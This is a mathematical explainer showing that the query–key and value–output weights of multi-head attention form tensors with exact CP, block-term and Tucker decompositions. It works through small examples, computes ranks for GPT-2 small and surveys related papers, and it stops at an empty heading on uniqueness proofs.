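# Multi-head attention as a low-rank tensor decomposition, and what that shows about transformer weights

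## Attention heads, their four weight matrices, and the basic tensor decompositions

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token to another. Each contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head has four matrices of learned weights: query, key, value and output. Multiplying these matrices in pairs and stacking the products from all the heads gives two three-way arrays of numbers, or tensors. Mathematicians have had ways to split tensors into simpler factors since the 1920s. It is harder to determine whether a factor of an attention tensor is also a working part of the network, which takes experiments on trained models as well as algebra.

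### One head, step by step

The model keeps a vector of $d$ numbers for each token. Each layer reads this vector through a linear map and adds its result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

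The row vector $x_i$ is the residual stream of token $i$, and the $N \times d$ matrix $X$ holds all $N$ tokens. The layer has $H$ heads of width $d_h$, usually with $H d_h = d$. Most of the small models Elhage and colleagues studied had 12 heads of width 64, so $d = 768$.

1. Three $d \times d_h$ matrices turn each $x_i$ into a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i W_V$.
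2. The dot product of a query with a key gives a score for that pair of tokens, $s_{ij} = q_i k_j^\top / \sqrt{d_h}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps the spread of the scores steady as heads get wider.
3. The softmax function turns the scores of token $i$ into positive weights that add up to one: $a_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}$. The sum stops at $i$ because a language model that predicts the next token must not see later ones. If only two tokens are visible and their scores are 0 and 1.1, their weights are about one quarter and three quarters.
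4. The head averages the values with these weights, $r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$, and a $d_h \times d$ output matrix carries the average back to full width. The layer adds $r_i W_O$ to the residual stream of token $i$.

A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight.

Descriptions of the full layer usually look a little different. Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, for instance, place the averages from all the heads side by side in one long row and multiply it by a single output matrix with $H d_h$ rows. The two descriptions agree. Cut the large matrix into $H$ blocks of $d_h$ rows, and the entries from head $h$ only ever meet the rows of block $h$:

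$$\left(r^1 \,|\, \cdots \,|\, r^H\right) W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^h W_O^h .$$

Software usually uses the left-hand side because one large matrix product runs faster than many small ones. The right-hand side is more useful for analysis because it shows that the heads of a layer compute independently and that the layer adds up their outputs.

### The QK matrix and the OV matrix

Substituting the first step into the second removes the queries and keys from the formula. The score becomes

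$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \, W_Q W_K^\top \, x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

and the only learned object in it is the $d \times d$ product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$, the head's QK matrix. The same substitution on the value side leaves $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, the OV matrix, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. Klein, Kusch and colleagues (2026), in *Tucker Attention*, write the whole layer in these terms:

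$$\mathrm{MHA}(X) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X\, W_{QK}^h X^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) X\, W_{OV}^h .$$

The four matrices therefore affect the layer's output only through two products. Doubling every number in $W_Q$ and halving every number in $W_K$, for example, changes the queries and keys but not the scores. Individual queries and keys are arbitrary to that extent, so an interpretation that rests on a single column of $W_Q$ needs further justification.

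Multiplying out the QK and OV products would be a poor way to run a model. In a layer with 12 heads and $d = 768$, the resulting matrices have about 14.2 million entries in total, compared with 2.4 million in the four original matrices. Most of these entries are redundant, because a product that passes through a space of width $d_h$ has rank at most $d_h$, which here is 64 out of a possible 768.

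Elhage and colleagues left out bias terms, which one can restore by giving every residual vector an extra coordinate fixed at one, and the normalisation step before each layer. This account also leaves out position, which is a more serious omission. Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. This puts a rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$ in the score, so one fixed QK matrix no longer describes the head at every distance, though the OV matrix is unaffected.

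*Tucker Bottleneck Attention for Multi-Dimensional Sequence Modeling* (2026) describes each head as a pair of operators, one that mixes tokens and depends on the input, and one that acts on the $d$ channels and stays fixed. If we hold the attention weights from some text constant, the layer is linear in $X$.

The division also limits what a head can do. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK matrix links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV matrix links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but nothing within the head links "in" to "mind". Because the weights are factored this way, such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights.

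### The induction circuit

The best-known mechanism built from attention heads needs at least two heads, in different layers, and many methods of analysis are tested on it. Suppose a text contains the name "Ralph", split into the tokens "R" and "alph", and later reaches "R" again. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the residual stream at "alph" includes the information that "R" came before it. In a later layer, a second head, called the induction head, forms its query from the current token, "R", and its keys from this copied information. "alph" therefore gets the highest attention score, and the OV matrix raises the probability that "alph" comes next. Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which words usually follow which don't help, and the heads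 still attended to the right places. After correcting a software error in their original analysis, they found that two of the induction heads in their model also used information from a head that attended to the last several tokens.

### Tensors, flattenings and ranks

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and each index is a mode, in the terms of the textbook chapter *Tensors and Their Subparts*. A vector has one mode and a matrix has two. A tensor with three modes is easiest to picture as a stack of matrices, its slices. In the examples below the first mode numbers the slices, so each slice stands in for the QK or OV matrix of one head. Take the $2 \times 2 \times 2$ tensor $\mathcal{T}$ with slices

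$$T_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first leaves the plane alone and the second turns it through a right angle.

Flattening a tensor along a mode means laying it out as a matrix with one row for each value of that mode's index. Along the head mode, each slice of $\mathcal{T}$ becomes a single row:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

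The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows. This always equals the number of linearly independent columns and the smallest number of outer products (a column vector times a row vector) that add up to the matrix. The corresponding counts for a tensor can differ, which is why there are several tensor decompositions and several meanings of rank.

A tensor's multilinear rank lists the number of independent rows in each flattening, with one number per mode. All three flattenings of $\mathcal{T}$ have rank 2, so its multilinear rank is $(2,2,2)$. Rank can also be defined as the smallest number of outer products that sum to the tensor, which leads to the CP decomposition. *Tensor Decompositions and Applications* (Kolda and Bader, 2009) presents the CP and Tucker decompositions as two ways to extend the singular value decomposition from matrices to tensors with more than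 two modes.

### CP, Tucker and block-term decompositions

**CP.** The CP decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of rank-one terms, each the outer product of one vector per mode:

$$\mathcal{T} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \circ a_r \circ b_r, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{hij} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_{r,h}\, a_{r,i}\, b_{r,j}.$$

The CP rank is the smallest $R$ that works. For the example tensor it is 3, with terms that Kolda and Bader list:

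$$\mathcal{T} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} \circ \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \circ \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} \circ \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} \circ \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} \circ \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} \circ \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two real terms are not enough. With two terms, the slices would have the form $T_1 = A D_1 B^\top$ and $T_2 = A D_2 B^\top$, where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal. Since $T_1$ is the identity, $T_2$ would equal $A D_2 D_1^{-1} A^{-1}$, which only stretches the plane along two fixed directions. But $T_2$ is a quarter turn, which has no such directions. So the CP rank of a tensor can exceed every entry of its multilinear rank. About 21% of tensors whose eight entries are drawn at random from a normal distribution have CP rank 3, and the other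 79% have rank 2.

Computing CP rank is also NP-hard in general, so analysts fit models with different numbers of terms and choose among them. A best approximation with a given number of terms may not exist. For example, the tensor with slices $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ and $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ has rank 3, but sums of two terms can approximate it arbitrarily closely as the terms grow without limit and nearly cancel. Large components that nearly cancel in a fitted CP model are therefore a warning that a best approximation may not exist.

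**Tucker.** The Tucker decomposition chooses a set of directions for each mode and records in a small core tensor $\mathcal{G}$ how strongly each combination of directions contributes:

$$\mathcal{T}_{hij} = \sum_{p=1}^{P} \sum_{q=1}^{Q} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathcal{G}_{pqr}\, U_{hp}\, A_{iq}\, B_{jr}.$$

The smallest core that reproduces a tensor exactly has dimensions equal to the tensor's multilinear rank, and standard matrix routines can compute it. For $\mathcal{T}$, this core is $2 \times 2 \times 2$, the same size as the tensor, so the decomposition doesn't compress it. A tensor $\mathcal{S}$ with slices $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ and $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$ can be compressed. Its head flattening has proportional rows, $(1,0,0,1)$ and $(2,0,0,2)$, and its multilinear rank is $(1,2,2)$. The core is then a single identity slice, and the head factor is the column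 $(1,2)^\top$. In an attention layer, this would mean two heads whose matrices differ only by a scale factor.

**Block-term.** De Lathauwer (2008), in *Decompositions of a Higher-Order Tensor in Block Terms*, introduced a family of decompositions whose building blocks are themselves small tensors. The member that matters for attention pairs one vector with one low-rank matrix in each block:

$$\mathcal{T} = \sum_{b=1}^{K} u_b \circ \left(A_b B_b^\top\right), \qquad A_b, B_b \text{ with } L \text{ columns each}.$$

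Each block has multilinear rank $(1,L,L)$. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, put the vector in the first mode, as here, while many other authors put it last. The example tensor splits into two blocks with $L = 2$:

$$\mathcal{T} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \circ \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} \circ \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

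Each block is one slice, tagged with its position in the stack. In a tensor this small, $L = 2$ does not restrict the matrices, but $L = 64$ does when the matrices are 768 wide.

### How the three are related

The general block-term decomposition includes Tucker and CP as special cases. In *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) define it as a sum of Tucker terms. A single term is a Tucker decomposition, and a sum of terms whose ranks are all 1 is a CP decomposition. CP is also a Tucker decomposition whose core is zero except where all three indices are equal, though this form is not always compact. For $\mathcal{T}$, the core would be $3 \times 3 \times 3$, which is larger than $\mathcal{T}$ itself.

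Tensorlab's *Decomposition in multilinear rank-(L_r,L_r,1) terms* notes that a block can always be expanded into CP terms, since a rank-$L$ matrix is a sum of $L$ outer products, each of which keeps the block's vector. The two blocks of $\mathcal{T}$ expand into four terms, one more than the minimum. The three-term version needs fewer because its first two terms each contribute to both slices. If the slices were heads, those terms would belong to neither head alone, so a decomposition with fewer terms can mix heads that the model computes separately. Under suitable conditions, the tensor determines CP and block-term factors essentially uniquely, but it determines Tucker factors only up to a choice of basis.

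"Low rank" can mean that each slice has few independent directions, that all the slices share a small set of directions along some mode, or that the tensor is a sum of a few rank-one terms or blocks. The table compares $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{S}$ with a third tensor, $\mathcal{R}$, whose slices are $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ and $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$.

| Tensor | Rank of each slice | Multilinear rank | CP rank | Blocks |
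|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{T}$ (identity, quarter turn) | 2 and 2 | (2, 2, 2) | 3 | two, with $L = 2$ |
| $\mathcal{S}$ (identity, twice the identity) | 2 and 2 | (1, 2, 2) | 2 | one, with $L = 2$ |
| $\mathcal{R}$ (one entry in each slice) | 1 and 1 | (2, 2, 2) | 2 | two, with $L = 1$ |

Both slices of $\mathcal{R}$ have rank one, but its multilinear rank is full because the slices use different directions. $\mathcal{S}$ has full-rank slices, but its head mode is redundant. Standard multi-head attention guarantees only low-rank slices, as in $\mathcal{R}$. As Klein and colleagues point out, its design limits the rank of each head's matrices but imposes no shared structure across heads, so any such structure in a trained model has to come from training.

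## Derivation: multi-head attention as a factored tensor

A layer with $H$ heads has $H$ QK matrices, each of size $d \times d$. Stacked in order, they form the QK tensor, an $H \times d \times d$ array with entries

$$(\mathcal{W}_{QK})_{hpq} = \left(W_Q^h W_K^{h\top}\right)_{pq}.$$

The index $h$ runs over the heads (the head mode), $p$ runs over the $d$ coordinates of the token that attends (the query mode), and $q$ runs over the coordinates of the token it attends to (the key mode). Tarasov and colleagues distinguish tensors like this one, whose indices have a meaning from the start, from tensors made by reshaping a matrix into an arbitrary number of modes.

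A model stores only the thin query and key matrices, not the QK tensor itself. These matrices already give exact CP, block-term and Tucker decompositions of the tensor, without any fitting.

### Three exact forms of the QK tensor

**CP form.** Let $a_\ell^h$ be column $\ell$ of $W_Q^h$ and $b_\ell^h$ column $\ell$ of $W_K^h$. A matrix product of this kind is a sum of outer products of columns:

$$W_Q^h W_K^{h\top} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{d_h} a_\ell^h\, b_\ell^{h\top}.$$

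To put this matrix in position $h$ of the stack, take its outer product with $u_h$, the vector of length $H$ that has a one in place $h$ and zeros elsewhere. Adding up the heads gives

$$\mathcal{W}_{QK} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{\ell=1}^{d_h} u_h \circ a_\ell^h \circ b_\ell^h,$$

a CP decomposition with $H d_h$ terms.

The factors become easier to see if we number the terms from 1 to $H d_h$, first those of head 1, then those of head 2, and so on. The query vectors are then the columns of the wide matrix $\overline{W}_Q = [W_Q^1 \,|\, \cdots \,|\, W_Q^H]$, and the key vectors are the columns of $\overline{W}_K$, built the same way. The head vectors are the columns of an $H \times H d_h$ matrix $M$. Row $h$ of $M$ has ones in the $d_h$ places that belong to head $h$ and zeros everywhere else, a pattern that Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, call "blocks-of-1". In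 these terms the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ in head $h$ is

$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{r=1}^{H d_h} M_{hr}\, (x_i a_r)(x_j b_r).$$

The layer computes $H d_h$ numbers for each attending token and $H d_h$ for each attended token, multiplies them in pairs, and adds up the products. $M$, which contains no learned numbers, determines which products go into each head's score. On the QK side, it is the only factor that divides the columns into heads.

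**Block-term form.** The $d_h$ terms of one head all have the same head vector, so we can take it outside the inner sum:

$$\mathcal{W}_{QK} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} u_h \circ \left(W_Q^h W_K^{h\top}\right).$$

This decomposition has one block per head, and each block is the outer product of a vector and a matrix of rank at most $d_h$. Domanov and De Lathauwer study the general form, and attention is the special case where the vectors, placed side by side, form the identity matrix. In signal processing, where people usually apply the decomposition, an algorithm has to recover both the vectors and the matrices from data, whereas the attention architecture fixes the vectors in advance.

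**Tucker form.** Go back to the CP form and give the query columns and the key columns separate indices, $r$ and $s$. The symbol $\delta_{rs}$, which is one when $r = s$ and zero otherwise, restores the pairing:

$$(\mathcal{W}_{QK})_{hpq} = \sum_{r,s=1}^{H d_h} \mathcal{C}_{hrs}\, (\overline{W}_Q)_{pr}\, (\overline{W}_K)_{qs}, \qquad \mathcal{C}_{hrs} = M_{hr}\, \delta_{rs}.$$

This is a Tucker decomposition with factor matrices $\overline{W}_Q$ and $\overline{W}_K$, an uncompressed head mode and a core $\mathcal{C}$ of size $H \times H d_h \times H d_h$. Klein and colleagues prove it as Theorem B.2 of their paper. Their version includes a permutation matrix, but it only reorders columns and disappears if the columns are listed head by head. Slice $h$ of the core is a diagonal matrix $D_h$ with row $h$ of $M$ along its diagonal, so each QK matrix is

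$$W_{QK}^h = \overline{W}_Q\, D_h\, \overline{W}_K^\top .$$

All the heads therefore use the same two wide matrices, and $D_h$ selects the columns that belong to head $h$. When $H d_h = d$, the core has as many entries as the full tensor, so an ordinary Tucker decomposition with a learned core would save no parameters. Attention saves parameters because its core is fixed, with $H d_h$ entries equal to one and the rest zero.

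The three forms group the same products differently, and all of them are exact. We therefore can't use exactness to decide whether the layer's natural unit is a column pair (the CP form), a whole head (the block-term form), or a subspace that several heads use (the Tucker form).

### A worked example with $d = 4$

Take $d = 4$, $H = 2$ and $d_h = 2$, and let $e_1, \dots, e_4$ be the unit vectors of the residual stream. Head 1 has query columns $e_1, e_2$ and key columns $e_2, e_3$. Head 2 has query columns $e_3, e_4$ and key columns $e_1, e_4$.

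For head 1 the product is $e_1 e_2^\top + e_2 e_3^\top$, and for head 2 it is $e_3 e_1^\top + e_4 e_4^\top$. The two slices of the QK tensor are

$$W_{QK}^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $u_1 = (1,0)^\top$ and $u_2 = (0,1)^\top$, the head factor and the four rank-one terms are

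$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix},$$

$$\mathcal{W}_{QK} = u_1 \circ e_1 \circ e_2 \;+\; u_1 \circ e_2 \circ e_3 \;+\; u_2 \circ e_3 \circ e_1 \;+\; u_2 \circ e_4 \circ e_4 .$$

The first two terms sum to the block of head 1, and the last two sum to the block of head 2. In the Tucker form, $\overline{W}_Q$ is the identity matrix, $\overline{W}_K$ has the columns $e_2, e_3, e_1, e_4$, and the core has the slices $D_1 = \mathrm{diag}(1,1,0,0)$ and $D_2 = \mathrm{diag}(0,0,1,1)$. Multiplying $D_1$ by $\overline{W}_K^\top$ keeps the rows $e_2^\top$ and $e_3^\top$ and sets the other two to zero, which gives $W_{QK}^1$.

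Now suppose the layer's input is three tokens with residual vectors $x_1 = e_2$, $x_2 = e_4$ and $x_3 = e_1 + e_4$, and the third token attends to all three. In head 1, the term $u_1 \circ e_1 \circ e_2$ matches the $e_1$ in $x_3$ with the $e_2$ in $x_1$, so the scores before scaling are 1, 0 and 0. In head 2, the term $u_2 \circ e_4 \circ e_4$ matches the $e_4$ in $x_3$ with the $e_4$ in $x_2$ and in $x_3$ itself, so the scores are 0, 1 and 1. After division by $\sqrt{2}$ and the softmax, head 1 gives the three tokens weights of about 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and head 2 gives them about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40.

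Every column here is a unit vector, so each term can be read as a rule, such as "if the attending token has feature 1 and the other token has feature 2, add one to the score in head 1." The columns of a trained model are dense vectors, so their terms are rarely this easy to interpret.

Each slice has rank 2. Flattening the tensor along the head mode gives two independent rows. Flattening it along the query mode gives the $4 \times 8$ matrix $[W_{QK}^1 \,|\, W_{QK}^2]$. Each row of this matrix has a single nonzero entry, and these entries are in columns 2, 3, 5 and 8, so the four rows are independent. The key-mode flattening has rank 4 for the same reason. The multilinear rank is therefore $(2,4,4)$, the largest possible for a $2 \times 4 \times 4$ tensor, even though each head uses only two of the four dimensions on the query side and two of the four on the key side.

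### In what sense the tensor is low rank

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has $H = 12$, $d = 768$ and $d_h = 64$. Its QK tensor in each layer has $12 \times 768 \times 768 = 7{,}077{,}888$ entries. The query and key matrices that generate it have $2 \times 768 \times 768 = 1{,}179{,}648$ parameters, one sixth as many. In general, the ratio of tensor entries to matrix parameters is $d / (2d_h)$. This ratio is 1 in the example above, so factoring that small tensor does not reduce the number of parameters.

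Each QK matrix has rank at most 64 because the head width is 64. The rank is exactly 64 if the head's query and key matrices both have independent columns.

**Multilinear rank.** The flattening along the query mode factors as

$$[\,W_{QK}^1 \,|\, \cdots \,|\, W_{QK}^H\,] = \overline{W}_Q \begin{pmatrix} W_K^{1\top} & & \\ & \ddots & \\ & & W_K^{H\top} \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the key matrix of every head has independent columns, the block-diagonal matrix on the right has independent rows, so multiplying by it doesn't change the rank. The query-mode rank then equals the rank of $\overline{W}_Q$. By the same argument, the key-mode rank equals the rank of $\overline{W}_K$ if every head's query matrix has independent columns. Without these conditions, the ranks of $\overline{W}_Q$ and $\overline{W}_K$ are only upper bounds on the mode ranks, which is how Klein and colleagues state them. For example,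 a head whose key matrix is zero contributes nothing to the tensor, however many independent columns its query matrix has.

In GPT-2 small, $\overline{W}_Q$ and $\overline{W}_K$ are square, $768 \times 768$. Square matrices with independent normal entries are invertible with probability one, so at random initialisation both have rank 768. The head-mode rank is then 12, because a weighted sum of the slices with weights $c_1, \dots, c_{12}$ equals $\overline{W}_Q \left(\sum_h c_h D_h\right) \overline{W}_K^\top$, and with invertible outer matrices this is zero only if every $c_h$ is zero. So the multilinear rank can be the full $(12, 768, 768)$ even though every slice has rank 64, because the different 64-dimensional subspaces for the twelve heads together span all 768 dimensions.

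Yang (2013) notes in *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* that general tensors also have the largest multilinear rank their shape allows. The exact multilinear rank of a QK tensor with invertible factors is therefore the same as that of an array of random numbers of the same shape.

**CP rank.** The CP form shows that 768 terms are enough. To see that fewer will not do when $\overline{W}_Q$ and $\overline{W}_K$ have full rank, suppose that some CP decomposition with $R$ terms reproduces the tensor, and add up its twelve slices. Each term $v \circ a \circ b$ contributes a multiple of the single outer product $a b^\top$ to that sum, so the sum has rank at most $R$. But the sum of the slices is

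$$\sum_{h=1}^{12} W_Q^h W_K^{h\top} = \overline{W}_Q\, \overline{W}_K^\top,$$

a product of two invertible $768 \times 768$ matrices, which has rank 768. Hence $R \ge 768$, and the CP rank is exactly 768. In the small example the sum of the slices has a single one in each row and each column. Its rank is 4, so the four terms are the minimum there too.

The flattenings give a slightly stronger result, because the CP rank is at least as large as every entry of the multilinear rank. If every head's query and key matrices have independent columns, it is enough for one of the two wide matrices to have rank 768.

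Both arguments need $H d_h \le d$. In *Talking-Heads Attention*, Shazeer, Lan and colleagues (2020) trained one model with 24 heads of width 64 at $d = 768$. Its CP form has 1,536 terms, but no flattening along the query or key mode can have rank above 768, so these arguments show only that the CP rank is between 768 and 1,536.

Although 768 is the full width of the residual stream, it is a low CP rank for a $12 \times 768 \times 768$ tensor, because a tensor's CP rank can be much higher than any of its dimensions. A rank-one term of this shape has $12 + 768 + 768 - 2 = 1{,}546$ free numbers. The 2 is subtracted because there are two independent ways to scale one vector up and another down without changing the term. A sum of 4,578 terms has at most 7,077,588 free numbers, 300 fewer than the tensor has entries, so almost every tensor of this shape needs at least 4,579 terms.

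| Property | QK tensor of GPT-2 small's shape, invertible $\overline{W}_Q$ and $\overline{W}_K$ | Random $12 \times 768 \times 768$ tensor |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of each slice | 64 | 768 |
| Multilinear rank | (12, 768, 768) | (12, 768, 768) |
| CP rank | 768 | at least 4,579 |
| Numbers that specify it | at most 1,179,648 | 7,077,888 |

So the QK tensor is low rank in two senses. Each of its slices has low rank, and the whole tensor is a sum of unusually few rank-one terms. The architecture does not make it low rank along the head, query or key mode.

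Klein and colleagues call multi-head attention the most efficient factorisation if the tensors have full rank, but this can only hold for tensors that already have the block structure of attention. Most tensors with full multilinear rank are not sums of twelve blocks of rank 64, and no setting of 1.18 million weights reproduces them.

### The OV tensor and the whole layer

The value side works in the same way. The OV tensor has entries

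$$(\mathcal{W}_{OV})_{hpq} = \left(W_V^h W_O^h\right)_{pq},$$

where $p$ now indexes the coordinates that head $h$ reads from the attended token and $q$ the coordinates that it writes to. If $c_\ell^h$ is column $\ell$ of $W_V^h$ and $g_\ell^h$ is row $\ell$ of $W_O^h$, turned into a column, then

$$\mathcal{W}_{OV} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{\ell=1}^{d_h} u_h \circ c_\ell^h \circ g_\ell^h = \sum_{h=1}^{H} u_h \circ \left(W_V^h W_O^h\right).$$

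The head factor is again $M$, and the Tucker form has the same core $\mathcal{C}$, with the wide value matrix and the transposed output matrix as its factors. All the counts stay the same. For GPT-2 small, the CP rank of the OV tensor is 768 if the wide value matrix and the output matrix are both invertible. Klein and colleagues stack the transposed OV matrices, so that the key mode of one tensor and the value mode of the other both come third. This changes only the order of the indices.

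The sum of the OV slices is the matrix that the layer would apply to a token if every head gave that token all of its attention. The corresponding QK sum, $\overline{W}_Q \overline{W}_K^\top$, was useful in the proof, but the layer never uses it because each head applies a separate softmax to its own scores.

With both tensors, coordinate $q$ of the layer's output for token $i$ is

$$y_{iq} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h \sum_{p=1}^{d} x_{jp}\, (\mathcal{W}_{OV})_{hpq}, \qquad a_{ij}^h = \underset{j \le i}{\mathrm{softmax}} \left( \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{p,q=1}^{d} x_{ip}\, (\mathcal{W}_{QK})_{hpq}\, x_{jq} \right).$$

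These two formulas contain every learned weight in the layer except the biases. Both tensors have a head mode, and the layer pairs slice $h$ of one with slice $h$ of the other. Renumbering the heads the same way in both tensors doesn't change the layer's output, but renumbering them only in the QK tensor would make each head attend where another head used to while still writing what it wrote before. An analysis that decomposes the two tensors separately, each with its own mixture of heads, loses this pairing and has to restore it afterwards.

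GPT-2 adds information about position to the residual stream itself, so one QK tensor serves for all distances between tokens. It also has biases, and Cordonnier and colleagues work out what they do to the scores. With biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$, written as row vectors, the score before scaling expands into four terms:

$$(x_i W_Q + b_Q)(x_j W_K + b_K)^\top = x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top + b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top + x_i W_Q b_K^\top + b_Q b_K^\top .$$

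The last two terms are the same for every attended token $j$. Adding the same constant to all of an attending token's scores leaves the softmax unchanged, so the key bias has no effect. The query bias reduces to one vector of $d$ numbers per head, $b_Q W_K^\top$, which raises or lowers an attended token's score according to its content, regardless of which token is attending. If the residual stream has an extra coordinate fixed at one, this vector is an extra row in each slice of the QK tensor.

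### History of the correspondence

Several groups have described attention with tensor decompositions since 2019, but they did not all decompose the same tensor.

*A Tensorized Transformer for Language Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a block-term decomposition to design a new layer. The layer multiplies its input by three learned matrices, which all the blocks share, and uses the resulting queries, keys and values as the factor matrices of a third-order tensor. Each block has its own diagonal core of trainable weights, and the layer averages the blocks. For a text of $N$ tokens, the result is an $N \times N \times N$ array, which the layer splits into matrices, concatenates and multiplies by an output matrix. The tensor's factors are activations that change with every text, so the tensor doesn't show which weights of a standard transformer belong together.

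According to a corollary in the paper, summing this array over one index recovers ordinary softmax attention. This can't hold for all inputs if the core is fixed, because doubling every query doubles the sum, whereas softmax attention always returns a weighted average of the values. Tarasov and colleagues point out that the construction also makes it hard to stop a token from using later tokens, and that the paper leaves this largely unexplained.

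Shazeer and colleagues described the weight tensors in March 2020, in a short section before their experiments. They define a general layer with two three-dimensional arrays of parameters, one used before the softmax and one after it, and observe that multi-head attention is the case where each array is a product of two factors. These arrays are the QK and OV tensors with the modes in a different order. Their proposal, talking-heads attention, adds a third factor to each array, a small matrix that mixes heads. In the block-term form of the QK tensor, this replaces the fixed vectors $u_h$ with learned ones, so one query–key block can contribute to the scores of several heads. They judged that the unfactored layer might have no practical use because of the resources it requires, but they trained one with 14,155,776 attention parameters per layer. It predicted text better than the factored baseline,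 which had a sixth as many.

Later in 2020, Cordonnier and colleagues wrote down the stacked QK matrices as a tensor to be decomposed. They had a good reason to stack the products rather than the query matrices. Suppose the query and key matrices of a second head equal those of the first, multiplied on the right by the same rotation. The two heads then compute identical scores, but a comparison of their query matrices column by column may find no resemblance. In the QK tensor they are simply two equal slices. (The paper adds that the column spaces of the two heads could then be orthogonal, which is a slip: rotating the columns of a matrix among themselves leaves their span unchanged.)

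Their method, collaborative attention, keeps the CP form but lets $M$ be any real matrix and lets the number of terms vary, so each head can use every column pair with its own weights. They left the value and output matrices unchanged. They show that $H d_h$ terms are enough to reproduce any standard layer exactly. The CP rank computed above shows that, if the query and key matrices are invertible, using fewer terms always changes the scores for some inputs. Compressing GPT-2 small below 768 terms therefore has to rely on the trained weights being close to a tensor of lower rank.

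*Tuformer* (Liu, Su and Huang, 2022) draws the whole layer as a tensor diagram, in which each array is a node with one line per mode, and a line joining two nodes stands for a sum over a common index. Since the softmax is not a sum of products, a dotted box marks the part of the diagram that has to be evaluated first. The paper then treats each of the $H d_h$ value columns as a head of width one and introduces a square matrix $C$ that determines which query–key column pairs count towards each head's scores. In standard attention $C$ has $d_h \times d_h$ blocks of ones down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which in the notation used here is $M^\top M$. All 64 value columns of a GPT-2 head therefore use the same attention pattern. If $C$ is learnable, the layer can have up to $H d_h$ different patterns.

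Other work stacks the weight matrices themselves. *TensorLLM* (2025) stacks each head's query, key, value and output matrices into a third-order tensor, and gives all the heads in a layer the same Tucker factor matrices but separate cores. Tarasov and colleagues describe a larger stack that adds a mode for the layer. These arrays can be useful for compression but are less suited to questions about mechanism, because doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ in one head changes the stacked weights, and possibly their ranks along some modes, but not the QK tensor.

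In 2026, Klein and colleagues treated the QK and OV tensors together and proved the Tucker form with its fixed core. They used it to compare standard attention with variants that share or compress keys and values. Their own layer replaces the sparse core with a smaller, dense, learned one and also compresses the head mode.

| Work | Tensor | Size | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | built from the queries, keys and values of one text | $N \times N \times N$ | block-term, with diagonal cores |
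| Shazeer and colleagues | QK and OV tensors | $d \times d \times H$ each | products of two or three factors |
| Cordonnier and colleagues | QK tensor | $H \times d \times d$ | CP |
| Liu and colleagues | all four stacks of head weights, joined in one diagram | $H \times d \times d_h$ each | fixed or learned matrix $C$ |
| *TensorLLM* | weight matrices of each head | third-order, one per head | Tucker, with shared factors |
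| Klein and colleagues | QK and OV tensors | $H \times d \times d$ each | Tucker |

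## Proofs of uniqueness: which parts of the factors the model's function fixes

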